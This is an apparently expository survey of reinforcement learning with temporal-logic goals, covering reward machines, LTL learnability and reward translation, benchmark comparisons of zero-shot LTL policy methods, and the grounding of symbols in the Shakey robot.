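Breaking a decoration now gives a reward of 0.9 or 1, which Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge as an unfortunate effect. Breaking decorations is still not the best plan, because every course of action that begins in u₀ gains exactly 0.9 in total. The successful walk above rises from 0.729 to 1.629, while a robot that breaks a decoration at once or stays in u₀ forever gets 0.9. But a learner that has not yet found the office sees only the immediate rewards, which can mislead it for a while. In the experiments, shaping helped Q-learning and the counterfactual method on grids, but not in the continuous environments.

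### What each notation can express

LTL has a version for sequences that end, often called finite-trace LTL, which has the same grammar but gives some formulas a different meaning. In full LTL, G F A means that the agent visits A infinitely often. On a finite sequence, it is true exactly when A holds at the last moment, so it no longer describes a patrol.

| Notation | Sequences | Example it can express | Example it cannot express |
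|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-trace LTL | finite | coffee before office, no decorations | an even number of visits to A |
| Full LTL | endless | visit A again and again forever | an even number of visits to A |
| Reward machine | the history so far | pay 1 after every second visit to A | pay according to an unlimited count of visits |

Neither form of LTL can express whether an event has happened an odd or even number of times, which a reward machine can track with two states. A reward machine can distinguish any set of histories that a regular expression can describe, whereas finite-trace LTL covers only the "star-free" regular languages. An extension called LDLf covers all regular languages. A reward machine can also give different rewards for different achievements, while an LTL formula is only true or false of a sequence. But a reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot count without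 limit.

It is harder to tell whether a reward machine can replace a formula about endless behaviour. The agent maximises a sum or an average of the rewards, and the policy that does this best may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

### How many samples a learner needs

Yang, Littman and Carbin asked which LTL goals an agent can learn with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. Under this guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow with the number of states and actions and with the precision demanded, but must not depend on the environment's unknown transition probabilities. They proved that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to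 determine whether it is true.

The reasoning starts with two small worlds in which the agent begins in state g and wants to reach state h, so the goal is F h. In one world, action 1 leads to h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. If an action has neither effect, the agent stays in g. The other world is the same except that the actions are swapped. In each world, repeating the action that can lead to h reaches it with probability 1, and repeating the other action never reaches it.

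As long as the agent has only ever remained in g, the worlds look identical and it can do no better than guess. The chance of this after N tries is (1 − p)^N. A guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, so a guarantee requires ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that is at least 16 tries if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough for every environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin then show how to build such a pair of worlds for any formula that is not finitary.

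A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent has to reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the right action succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts. A wrong guess then barely lowers the chance of success, so the agent is close to optimal without knowing which world it is in.

The office formula is not finitary, since a robot that has not fetched the coffee after a million steps may still do so. The theorem therefore applies to it and rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible environment, though robots may still be able to learn to fetch coffee. Yang, Littman and Carbin also tested existing algorithms for LTL goals, which found near-optimal policies but needed more samples as p fell. A user who does not know p therefore cannot tell when to stop sampling.

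### A change of one in a million

Small errors about the environment can matter even without learning. For example, a robot might have two states, upright and fallen, and be unable to get up once it falls. Its goal is G upright, and while upright it can choose between two gaits.

| Environment | Chance of falling per step, gait 1 | Chance of falling per step, gait 2 | Best gait |
|---|---|---|---|
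| A | 0 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| B | 0.000001 | 0 | 2 |

In environment A, gait 1 satisfies the goal with probability 1. Gait 2 keeps the robot upright for n steps with probability 0.999999ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so it satisfies the goal with probability 0. In environment B, the two gaits' probabilities of satisfying the goal are swapped. Each transition probability differs by at most a millionth between the environments, yet the best policy changes and gait 1's probability of success drops from 1 to 0.

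A discounted return barely distinguishes the two gaits. If the robot earns 1 for every step on its feet and γ = 0.9, the safe gait is worth 10 and the riskier one about 9.9999. That may be closer to what a designer cares about, since the riskier gait still has a 99% chance of keeping the robot upright for 10,000 steps. Much of the difficulty comes from taking "always" literally for a machine that will run for a few years.

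### From formulas to rewards

Translating a formula into a discounted return gains stability but cannot always preserve the goal, as Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) show in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. Even for a simple "eventually" goal, there are environments where no reward machine with a discounted return favours the right policy under all transition probabilities. This holds even when the designer knows the states, actions and labels in advance.

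Suppose that a robot can reach an office by a staircase or a lift. The stairs get it there in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise strand it for good. The lift always arrives in the end, but once the robot is inside, the chance of arriving is only 1% per step. For the goal F office the lift is better, with probability 1 against 0.9. Now let arrival pay 1:

| Discount factor | Chance of the lift arriving, per step | Return from the stairs | Return from the lift | Preferred |
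|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.08 | stairs |
| 0.999 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.91 | lift |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.50 | stairs |

Raising γ solves the problem in the first building, but the problem returns in the next building, where the lift is slower. The formula F office is correct in both buildings, but the reward computed from it fails in the second, much as a fixed penalty for bad states failed in the example by Littman and colleagues. A designer who reuses a reward machine in a new environment should therefore check the discount factor as well as the labelling function.

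Alur and colleagues find that the long-run average reward per step works for "eventually" and "always". For F office, the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after the first arrival, so the expected average equals the probability of arriving. However, learning algorithms for average rewards have no general guarantees without further assumptions about the environment.

Average reward can rank policies wrongly when the goal is "visit A again and again forever". If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit, a policy that is certain to visit A every hundredth step has an average of 0.01. A policy that stays at A forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise never gets there has an average of 0.9, although it is less likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that reads only propositions has this problem in some environment, because visits can always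 be rare enough to bring the average down. They leave open whether a designer could build a suitable machine for each environment, but the designer would then lose the advantage of writing one machine and reusing it.

### Remedies and their price

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a scheme of rewards and discount factors whose best policy maximises the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin reconcile this with the negative results by explaining that the scheme is correct only once its parameters are close enough to a limit. How close they must be depends on the transition probabilities, so the designer faces the same choice as in the lift example.

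Some information about the environment can restore the guarantee. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the agent can calculate how long it must explore before it can trust what it has seen. The designer can also set a deadline, which makes the goal finitary. In LTL, "a holds for 100 steps" is a conjunction of 100 terms, so researchers have devised shorter notations for such goals. Other algorithms report the best guarantee they can reach in the time available, though they may not reach any.

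Littman and colleagues instead change the meaning of the LTL operators so that each one expires after a random time. If the chance of expiring is 0.1 per step, "eventually" means within a random period that averages about ten steps. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies a logic in which later events count for less. Small changes in the transition probabilities then have only small effects, which makes PAC learning possible without further assumptions. If the whole formula uses one discount factor, it also translates into a reward machine with finitely many states.

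An agent can learn this goal reliably, but it differs from the original goal. With an expiry chance of 0.1 per step, the robot would again take the stairs, because the lift is unlikely to arrive in time. This is better than plain LTL if the designer wants the coffee within a few minutes, but it is the wrong choice if the robot is delivering something irreplaceable. The designer also needs to reconsider the time scale whenever the robot moves to a place where everything takes longer.

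### Machines that test raw values

The symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider, which need no labelling function, have a test of the raw state, called a guard, on each transition. The guards are formulas of linear arithmetic. On a continuous floor plan, the transition for coffee might have the guard

3 ≤ x < 4 ∧ 6 ≤ y < 7

where an ordinary reward machine has "c". For every machine state and every raw state exactly one next state must follow, so guards that lead to different states may not overlap, and together the guards must cover all cases. Krug and Neider's learning method updates the estimates for all machine states at once, like the counterfactual method, and they prove that it converges under the same conditions as Q-learning.

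They also give an algorithm that finds the reward machine from the agent's experience. It starts with a one-state machine and trains the agent on it. When the environment gives a reward that differs from the machine's, the algorithm adds the history that led to it to a list of counterexamples and builds a new machine consistent with all of them. The user supplies either the possible guards or templates for them. The algorithm suits an environment that already gives the right reward when the user cannot see why, and the finished machine shows the steps of the task.

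The guard above, like the lookup table L_grid, fits only one floor plan. If a camera replaces the position sensor, somebody has to rewrite the guard, but a person could hardly write a linear formula that recognises a coffee machine from 12,288 pixel values. The learning algorithm can find new guards only if the new environment gives the right reward, so somebody must already have worked out how to recognise success there.

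In return, the designer can inspect the whole goal in one place. If the designer confused the water cooler with the coffee machine, the mistake would be visible in the guard, though nobody could find it by inspecting φ. The designer can also recover an ordinary reward machine by naming each guard. Once "coffee" stands for 3 ≤ x < 4 ∧ 6 ≤ y < 7 wherever it occurs, the list of names and guards is a labelling function, which the designer can replace without changing the machine.

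## Training a policy to follow formulas it has not seen

An agent trained for one formula has to learn again when the formula changes, for example from "coffee" to "mail", even though it may already have learned how to reach both. The alternative is to give the policy the formula as a second input, π(a | s, φ), and train it on many formulas in the hope that it can carry out new ones without further training, which is called zero-shot performance.

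During training, a program draws a formula at random, lets the policy act, and checks whether the resulting labels satisfy the formula. The aim is to maximize the average probability of success. All the methods below assume that a correct labelling function is given.

A policy trained on a single formula can treat the state of the reward machine as just a number, because u₁ always means "coffee fetched". Under another formula, u₁ could mean something else. The policy therefore needs a description of its progress that it can interpret for formulas it has not seen, and the methods differ mainly in how they describe this progress.

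### Encoding the remaining formula

Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced LTL2Action in 2021. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program rewrites the formula after each label to state what remains to be satisfied. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, then encodes the formula's syntax tree as a list of numbers. The policy receives this list along with the raw state, and earns a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true.

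Progression takes little computation because the program only computes the next step. But the network has to learn from rewards alone what "until" and "and" mean. The method also can't handle goals such as "visit A again and again forever", because that formula never progresses to "true", so the agent never receives a reward.

### From an automaton to conditions to reach and avoid

In DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate introduced in 2025, a program converts the formula into an automaton before the policy acts. It then finds the paths that satisfy the formula and gives the policy one of them as a sequence of steps. Each step lists the labels to reach and the labels to avoid.

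Suppose that the office robot must collect the coffee (c) and the mail (m) in either order, and must not step on a decoration (d) before it has both:

χ = (¬d U c) ∧ (¬d U m)

Progression gives an automaton with the states below, plus "done" and "failed".

| State | after {c} | after {m} | after {d} | after any other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (both missing) | q₁ | q₂ | failed | q₀ |
| q₁ (mail missing) | q₁ | done | failed | q₁ |
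| q₂ (coffee missing) | done | q₂ | failed | q₂ |

The program then proceeds as follows.

1. It searches for paths from q₀ to "done" and finds two, one through q₁ and one through q₂.
2. For each step on a path, it collects the labels that lead to the next state on that path. These are the labels to reach.
3. It also collects the labels that lead anywhere else, apart from those that leave the state unchanged. These are the labels to avoid.

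| Path | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| coffee first | reach c, avoid m and d | reach m, avoid d |
| mail first | reach m, avoid c and d | reach c, avoid d |

The program chooses between the paths using the value function, an estimate of the expected return that the agent learns along with its policy. If decorations surround the mail, for instance, one order may have a higher estimate than the other. The program chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

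On the coffee-first path, the robot tries to avoid the mail, although picking it up early would do no harm. If the robot picks it up anyway, the automaton moves to q₂ and the program selects a new sequence. At worst, the robot makes an unnecessary detour around the mail.

The policy trains on random sequences of conditions, starting with easy ones, so it doesn't need formulas during training. It can later follow any formula that translates into similar sequences.

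Some goals concern endless behaviour, such as F G green, which requires the robot to eventually enter the green zone and stay there forever. No finite history can show that it has done so. The automata in these methods therefore include a jump, which the robot takes when it predicts that it can stay in green from then on. After the jump, any moment outside green counts as failure. For the policy, the jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the world.

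DeepLTL lists every label in a condition separately, and these lists become long when many propositions can be true together. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) replaces each list with the shortest equivalent Boolean formula. For example, with four propositions p, q, r and s, the labels {p}, {p, q}, {p, s} and {p, q, s} become p ∧ ¬r. The paper's system, StructLTL, learns a vector for each proposition and combines the vectors according to the formula's "and", "or" and "not". A policy that has learned to carry a crate and to enter region A can then use both skills when it has to do them together. StructLTL also lets later steps in the sequence modify the vector for the current step.

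### One subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy only the next step. The system, GenZ-LTL, would begin the task χ with "reach c, avoid d" or "reach m, avoid d". It does not avoid the mail on the way to the coffee, because it avoids only labels that would take it off every successful path. The policy never receives a whole sequence, so its input looks the same whether the formula is long or short.

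GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a constraint instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. Let h(s) be positive in forbidden states and at most 0 elsewhere, and let V_h(s) be the largest value of h that the agent will encounter from s onward. Training maximizes reward while keeping V_h(s) at or below 0 wherever possible. Where a violation is inevitable, it minimizes V_h(s).

The system can also simplify the observations. Suppose a robot measures the distance to the nearest zone of each colour in every direction, and has to reach blue while avoiding green and yellow. The system gives the policy the blue distances as "reach" readings and, for each direction, the smaller of the green and yellow distances as the "avoid" reading. If green is 2 metres away and yellow is 5, the "avoid" reading is 2 metres. The policy then only has to learn to reach one kind of zone and avoid another, whatever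 their colours. This works only if each proposition has its own sensor readings, all of the same kind, and someone has designed a sensible way to merge them.

If the agent doesn't reach a subgoal within a time limit, the program switches to another one that could also advance the task. The limit depends on the longest time that any subgoal took at the end of training.

Guo and colleagues tested several methods in two simulated worlds. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid with letters in random cells. In ZoneEnv, a robot drives among randomly placed coloured zones, which it detects with lidar, a sensor that measures distances. The figures below are averages over four formulas in each world, with five training runs and 100 attempts per run. Guo and colleagues wrote the LetterWorld formulas to be especially complex and took the ZoneEnv formulas from the work on DeepLTL.

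| Method | LetterWorld: success | LetterWorld: violation | ZoneEnv: success | ZoneEnv: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 24% | 20% | 57% | 17% |
| DeepLTL | 76% | 1% | 91% | 4% |
| GenZ-LTL | 95% | 0% | 99% | 1% |

In the remaining attempts, the agent neither satisfied nor violated the formula before time ran out. Nearly all of DeepLTL's failures in LetterWorld were of this kind. Violations became much more common on endless tasks, where each attempt lasted ten times as long as in training. On two of the three endless tasks in ZoneEnv, DeepLTL violated the formula in 39% and 38% of attempts, and GenZ-LTL in 7% and 3%.

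### Automaton states with a meaning attached

DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list its successful paths before the agent can act. Abate and colleagues tested it on LetterWorld formulas that offered six alternative routes of four places each, with one proposition to avoid throughout. The automata had 1,072 states on average, and DeepLTL had still not acted after 600 seconds. StructLTL uses the same kind of search, so it probably has a similar limit. Abate and colleagues' own method, SemLTL, satisfied 91% of these tasks and built fewer than seven states per attempt on average.

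SemLTL can build each state of its automaton when the agent reaches it, without knowing the rest of the automaton, because each state comes with formulas that explain what it means. The main one is the remaining formula, as in LTL2Action. A second formula tracks what the agent must do repeatedly and resets each time the agent has done it.

Instead of leaving a network to interpret the formulas, SemLTL computes numbers from them. One of these, called trueness, is a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. To calculate it, the program replaces each temporal part with a variable and counts the combinations of truth values that make the result true. The task χ becomes x₁ ∧ x₂, which is true in one case out of four, so its trueness is 0.25. After the robot fetches the coffee, only ¬d U m remains, with a trueness of 0.5. The policy receives the change that each possible label would cause:

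| Next label | Remaining formula | Change in trueness |
|---|---|---|
| {c} | ¬d U m | +0.25 |
| {m} | ¬d U c | +0.25 |
| {d} | false | −0.25 |
| {office} | χ | 0 |

The measure ignores how the parts relate over time. For example, F r ∧ G ¬r has a trueness of 0.25, although nothing can satisfy it.

### When the nearest subgoal rules out a later one

Abate and colleagues describe a robot in front of two one-way conveyor belts. Each belt leads to a room with a parcel. One room also contains a hammer, and the other a wrench. The robot is given one of two equally likely tasks: fetch a parcel and then the hammer, or fetch a parcel and then the wrench. A policy that sees only the first subgoal, "parcel", can't tell which belt to take. It can succeed at most half the time, because the robot can't come back for the other tool. Researchers call this failure myopia. The hierarchical method of Toro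 Icarte and colleagues showed a milder form of myopia by always choosing the nearest coffee machine.

GenZ-LTL solves subgoals greedily by design, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss a solution that exists. They suggest trying different sequences of subgoals if the agent can restart in the same environment. Switching subgoals after a timeout doesn't help on the conveyor, because by then the robot is in the wrong room.

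DeepLTL and StructLTL avoid this limit by also giving the policy the later steps, and LTL2Action gives it the whole remaining formula. Trueness measures only the immediate effect of a label, so SemLTL would be myopic if it used trueness alone. SemLTL therefore adds a number for each pair of propositions, which measures how much the second proposition matters once the first has come true. For "parcel, then hammer", the number is 1 for parcel and hammer and 0 for parcel and wrench. With these numbers, SemLTL learned the best policy on the conveyor, and without them it stayed at 50%.

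In a harder test, the robot drives in a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple zone removes all the green zones for the rest of the attempt. Jackermeier and colleagues included three formulas that require the robot to take this into account:

| Method | Success on the three formulas |
|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 28%, 35%, 35% |
| GenZ-LTL | 49%, 65%, 51% |
| DeepLTL | 88%, 89%, 78% |
| StructLTL | 94%, 94%, 92% |

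When GenZ-LTL succeeded, it needed fewer steps than StructLTL, for example an average of 181 against 238 on the first formula. These averages cover only successful attempts, so part of the difference may be because GenZ-LTL succeeded mainly on easier layouts.

Giving the policy the whole task doesn't guarantee that it will plan ahead, because it must still learn to use the information about later steps. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compares six methods on a larger set of tasks in this world. SemLTL, whose policy had this information, succeeded in 67.5% of attempts, slightly less than GenZ-LTL with 70.0%, while StructLTL reached 92.7%.

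### Six methods under the same conditions

Results from different papers are difficult to compare because research groups use different tasks, training settings and code. The JAXOLOTL benchmark suite implements all six methods in one framework. The sixth method, GCRL-LTL, dates from 2023 and pursues one proposition at a time. JAXOLOTL is also much faster than the original programs. For example, ten training runs of GenZ-LTL in ZoneEnv take 3.7 minutes instead of 13.4 hours.

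The table gives average success rates on tasks that end. The rates come from ten training runs, with 512 attempts per formula. In FrankaZoneEnv, the agent controls a robot arm among zones. In Warehouse, it moves crates and vases between regions, and several propositions are often true at once.

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | FrankaZoneEnv | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
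| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| GenZ-LTL, simplified observations | 99% | 100% | 100% | not applicable |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |

Much of GenZ-LTL's lead comes from the simplified observations. Without them, its success rate with the robot arm drops from 100% to 45%, and in Warehouse its simplification doesn't apply. StructLTL is the strongest overall of the methods that work without such preparation. Some of the other differences are uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for GCRL-LTL with the robot arm extends 27 points either way.

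Jackermeier is also an author of DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL, so an independent comparison would be useful. But the benchmark's results don't consistently favour these methods, and its versions of all six came within 1.1% of the original programs' success rates in ZoneEnv. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. SemLTL matched DeepLTL at 98% on a set of established LetterWorld tasks in its own paper, but is eight points behind in the benchmark.

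In another experiment, Jackermeier and colleagues trained the robot arm with increasing numbers of propositions but always tested it on the same tasks, which use only eight. Every method got worse except GenZ-LTL with simplified observations. By 11 propositions, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of their success. StructLTL did best among the general methods up to nine propositions and then declined sharply.

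They attribute this mainly to grounding, even though the labelling function was given and made no mistakes. The labelling function indicates when the robot is at the coffee machine, but not where the machine is when the robot is somewhere else. To get there, the policy must learn which sensor readings relate to "coffee". The trained policy thus contains a second link between symbols and raw state, which nobody wrote down and a designer can't simply replace. If the robot gets a new kind of sensor, a correct new labelling function will restore the goal, but the policy may still be unable to pursue it.

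### What is new in each test

"Zero-shot" can refer to several kinds of novelty, and these experiments cover some much better than others.

| What is new | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Longer formulas | StructLTL and GenZ-LTL on chains of up to 12 subgoals |
| New combinations of known propositions | all the methods on new formulas, and StructLTL on longer conjunctions |
| New propositions | PlatoLTL on known predicates with varying parameters |
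| New layouts | random positions in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, and zones of different size and number |
| New perception | no test |

StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two steps but still had high success rates on chains of up to 12 steps, and it did better on them than the methods it was compared with. GenZ-LTL, tested separately, also kept a high success rate on chains of up to 12 steps.

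Jackermeier and colleagues trained StructLTL in Warehouse on conditions that joined at most two propositions with "and", then tested it on conditions that joined three. Its success rates on six such tasks ranged from 77% to 97%, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL. So a policy can learn every proposition in a formula and still fail almost completely on a new combination of them.

LetterWorld and ZoneEnv place their letters and zones at random in every attempt, so new layouts are only a limited test because they come from the same range of arrangements as in training. Guo and colleagues went further by changing the size of the zones and the number of zones per colour. All the methods did worse as the zones became larger or more numerous, though GenZ-LTL remained the best.

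New propositions are harder, because most of these policies learn a separate vector for each proposition and so have none for a proposition absent from training. GenZ-LTL's simplified observations can avoid this problem. If a robot can measure distances to purple zones in the same way as to green ones, the program can present purple as the thing to reach, and the policy doesn't need a vector for purple. But somebody still has to supply the purple readings and a labelling function for "purple". Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlatoLTL* that many robots' observations don't divide up so neatly. For example, it isn't clear how to merge the rows of a table of objects and their positions into a single "avoid" reading.

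PlatoLTL builds propositions from predicates with parameters. For instance, the predicate pos(x, y, z) is true when the robot or its gripper is at position (x, y, z). A small neural network for each predicate turns the parameters into the vector that represents the proposition in the goal. The designer can therefore name a position that never occurred in training, and the policy will receive a vector close to those of nearby positions. A method that divides space into cells instead must learn a separate vector for each of hundreds or thousands of cells.

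In simulations of a four-legged robot walking between coloured zones, PlatoLTL satisfied each formula in 94.9% to 99.7% of attempts. In a grid world with target coordinates, the range was 85.5% to 99.9%. The alternatives, such as dividing the parameters into cells or adding them to the observations, generally did much worse. These results show that one policy can handle many parameter values. They are weaker evidence that it can handle new propositions, because Cloete and colleagues report success for each formula but don't separate out values outside the training range. A new position between familiar ones is also fairly similar to what the policy saw in training.

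A robot arm that had to pick up and place cubes almost never succeeded by chance, and its success rates were near zero until Cloete and colleagues added reward shaping based on a rough measure of how close each predicate was to being true. Following only the predicate furthest from being true would guide the gripper to a point between the cube and its destination. A person therefore marks "holding the cube" as a condition that lasts while the robot does other things, and the shaping directs the robot to grasp the cube first. Success rates then rose to between 75.7% and 97.1%. The improvement came from easier exploration during training, so it is little evidence of how well the policy handles new propositions.

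PlatoLTL cannot handle a new predicate. A designer can ask a trained robot to go to a new position, but not to find a wet floor if "wet" was not among its predicates. The designer must know all the predicates in advance and supply a labelling function for each that gives the right answer for every parameter value.

None of these experiments changes how the agent perceives its environment after training, for example by replacing lidar with a camera. The labelling functions in the benchmark read the simulator's state, which is not available to a robot in a real building. Cloete and colleagues leave learned or uncertain labelling functions to future work, as do Jackermeier and colleagues.

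## Grounding by hand in early robots, and what their critics said

From 1966 to 1972, long before these methods, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on a mobile robot called Shakey. They stated its goals in logic and grounded the logical symbols by hand, writing the programs that connected them to a real building.

### Sentences about rooms, doors and boxes

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the main parts of the project's technical reports. Shakey was a wheeled platform with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors called cat-whiskers. A large computer did the reasoning and controlled the robot by radio.

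The computer stored its model of the building as sentences in predicate logic, for example:

- INROOM(BOX2, RCLK): BOX2 is in the room with the clock
- JOINSROOMS(DPDPCLK, RPDP, RCLK): this door joins the computer room to the clock room
- UNBLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK): nothing blocks the door on the clock-room side

For the main experiments, the model had 170 such sentences about seven rooms and three boxes. It also gave the coordinates, in feet, of walls, doors and corners. An experimenter could type in more sentences.

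Some sentences in the model came from the camera. To locate a box, a program pointed the camera at the box's recorded position and erased everything in the picture above the line where the wall should meet the floor. It divided the rest into regions and identified the floor by its size, shape, brightness and low position. It then looked for neighbouring regions that could be faces of the box, and calculated the box's position from the corners where it touched the floor. This worked only if the robot's distance from the walls was already correct in the model to within about a foot, so an error in that distance could make the box's recorded position wrong too.

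Other sentences came from routines that updated the model themselves. For example, the routine that pushed a box in front of a door also replaced UNBLOCKED with BLOCKED.

The engineers had also prepared the surroundings, which a 1968 report calls "real, but contrived". The objects were plain boxes and wedges painted red, grey or white. Red had replaced black because the range finder needed reflected light. Evenly spaced ceiling lights and light-coloured walls and floors nearly eliminated shadows, and a dark moulding marked where the walls met the floor. Even so, the program that checked whether a path was clear at first misidentified the texture of the floor tiles as obstacles at steep camera angles. Shakey's labelling function depended partly on paint and lighting that an ordinary office would have lacked.

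### From a goal to wheel motions

Shakey's planner was called STRIPS. As Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, explain, it searches for a sequence of operators that turns the initial model into one in which the goal is provable. An operator describes an action by its preconditions, the sentences it deletes and the sentences it adds. This is the operator BLOCK(d, r, b), which blocks door d in room r with box b:

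| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | INROOM(ROBOT, r), INROOM(b, r), PUSHABLE(b), UNBLOCKED(d, r), and d joins r to some other room |
| Deletions | UNBLOCKED(d, r), the old positions of the robot and b, and all sentences about what either is next to |
| Additions | BLOCKED(d, r, b), NEXTTO(ROBOT, b) |

In one experiment, a person typed an English instruction to use BOX2 to block the door DPDPCLK from the clock room. A program translated it into the goal BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2). STRIPS could not prove this goal from the model, so it looked for an operator that would add it and found BLOCK. The robot was two rooms away, so one of BLOCK's preconditions was not met, and meeting it became the next subgoal. The finished plan had five steps: go to the first door, go through it, go to the second door, go through it, and block DPDPCLK with BOX2.

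Prewritten routines then carried out each step. For BLOCK they worked as follows.

1. A path planner found a route for the box around BOX1, in two straight legs.
2. For each leg, the robot drove to a point behind the box and rolled forward until a front whisker touched it.
3. The lowest-level routine switched off the reflex that stops the robot when a whisker touches something. It computed how far to roll by taking the distance from the robot to the target and subtracting 1.5 feet for the front of the robot and the radius of the box. If the target is 10 feet away and the box has a radius of 1.5 feet, the command is to roll 7 feet.
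4. Each step of a drive motor moved the wheel by 1/32 of an inch, so 7 feet took 2,688 steps.
5. The routine then checked whether the box was close enough to the target, had gone past it or had slipped off. It could push again, but by default no more than three times.

STRIPS itself did not account for the box's route, so its plans could include a push for which no path existed. Later planners search for the symbolic steps and the motions together.

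Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, describes plans that took hours to carry out and worked "on a very good day". But the STRIPS way of describing actions long outlasted the robot, and Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that automatic planning research often relied on it for many years. People still had to write the operators, and Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) note in their review that planning systems received a separate set for each domain.

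### Checking a plan with a triangle table

A plan can fail partway through, or part of it can become unnecessary. A program called PLANEX therefore supervised execution, using a triangular table that recorded each fact a step needed and whether that fact came from an earlier step or from the initial situation.

Suppose that the robot is in room R1 and must fetch a box from room R2. The plan is to go through the door and push the box back. For each point in the plan, PLANEX can read from the table everything that the remaining steps require:

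| Facts required | Next step |
|---|---|
| box in R1 | none, the goal is met |
| robot in R2, box in R2, door joins R2 to R1 | push the box through the door |
| robot in R1, box in R2, door joins R1 to R2 | go through the door |

PLANEX looks for the row nearest the goal whose facts are all true, carries out that row's step, and checks the table again. If the robot gets stuck on its way to R2, it tries the door again. If a person has already brought the box to R1, the robot stops. If the box is now in a third room that has no door to R1, no row applies and STRIPS must make a new plan. The table leaves out facts that the plan doesn't need, such as the direction the robot is facing, so changes in them don't interrupt the plan.

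Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended the system to store a plan with parameters in place of particular rooms, doors and boxes. This let the robot recover in the experiment with BOX2 when the experimenters placed an extra box in front of the second door. The camera program detected the box, named it BOX3, and added a sentence saying that it blocked the door. PLANEX found that the same five-step plan would work from the robot's present room if the robot went through the computer room instead, so STRIPS did not have to plan again.

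However, PLANEX tested the facts against the model, so it could respond to a change only after a sensor detected it. If someone had removed BOX2 while the robot was two rooms away, the table would still have shown the plan as sound. The system also assumed that BOX3 could be pushed, which Nilsson's volume calls perhaps optimistic.

### Correcting the robot's position

The computer tracked the robot's position by adding up its movements, so small errors accumulated. The model therefore included an estimate of the probable error, which the system increased after every movement. When the estimate exceeded the tolerance for the current action, the robot took a picture of a landmark, such as a door frame or a corner.

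The program chose the landmark from the model, aimed the camera at it and found the dark moulding in the picture. It fitted straight lines to the moulding and calculated the robot's position from where the lines ended or crossed. The result was accurate to within 5 to 10% of the distance and 5 degrees of direction. At 7.5 feet from the landmark, the error could be 4.5 to 9 inches. An error of 5 degrees would take the robot about 1.7 feet off course over a 20-foot roll, nearly the default tolerance of 2 feet for pushing a box. A second landmark could improve the estimate because the errors were random.

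### The frame problem

Suppose a parcel lies on BOX1 and the robot pushes the box 3 feet east. The parcel moves too, while BOX2 stays where it was. In ordinary logic, neither fact follows from a sentence that gives BOX1's new position. Someone would have to state which facts each action leaves unchanged. With Shakey's 170 sentences and eight operators, that could take 1,360 separate statements, although general rules could cover many of them at once. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

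STRIPS keeps every sentence that an operator doesn't delete. This rule gives the right answer for BOX2 but the wrong one for the parcel, unless whoever wrote the push operator thought of parcels. Shakey's designers partly addressed such side effects by having the action routines update only a small set of basic facts, such as positions. Each of the other sentences carried a list of the basic facts it depended on. If "the parcel is beside the door" listed the old position of BOX1 as a reason, the system would delete the sentence the next time a program looked it up. The system would then have no answer instead of a wrong one, but a person still had to supply the dependency.

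### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

Shakey's computer would have produced the same plan if BOX2 had meant a chair, or nothing at all. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asks how symbols can have meaning for the system itself, not only for the people who interpret them. He compares a purely symbolic system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

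Harnad's answer has three levels. Iconic representations are internal copies of what the senses receive, which let a system compare things. Categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish a category, such as those that all horses share. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, which the system can combine into new ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they see. Harnad suggests using neural networks to learn the features, and later systems do learn perception from labelled images.

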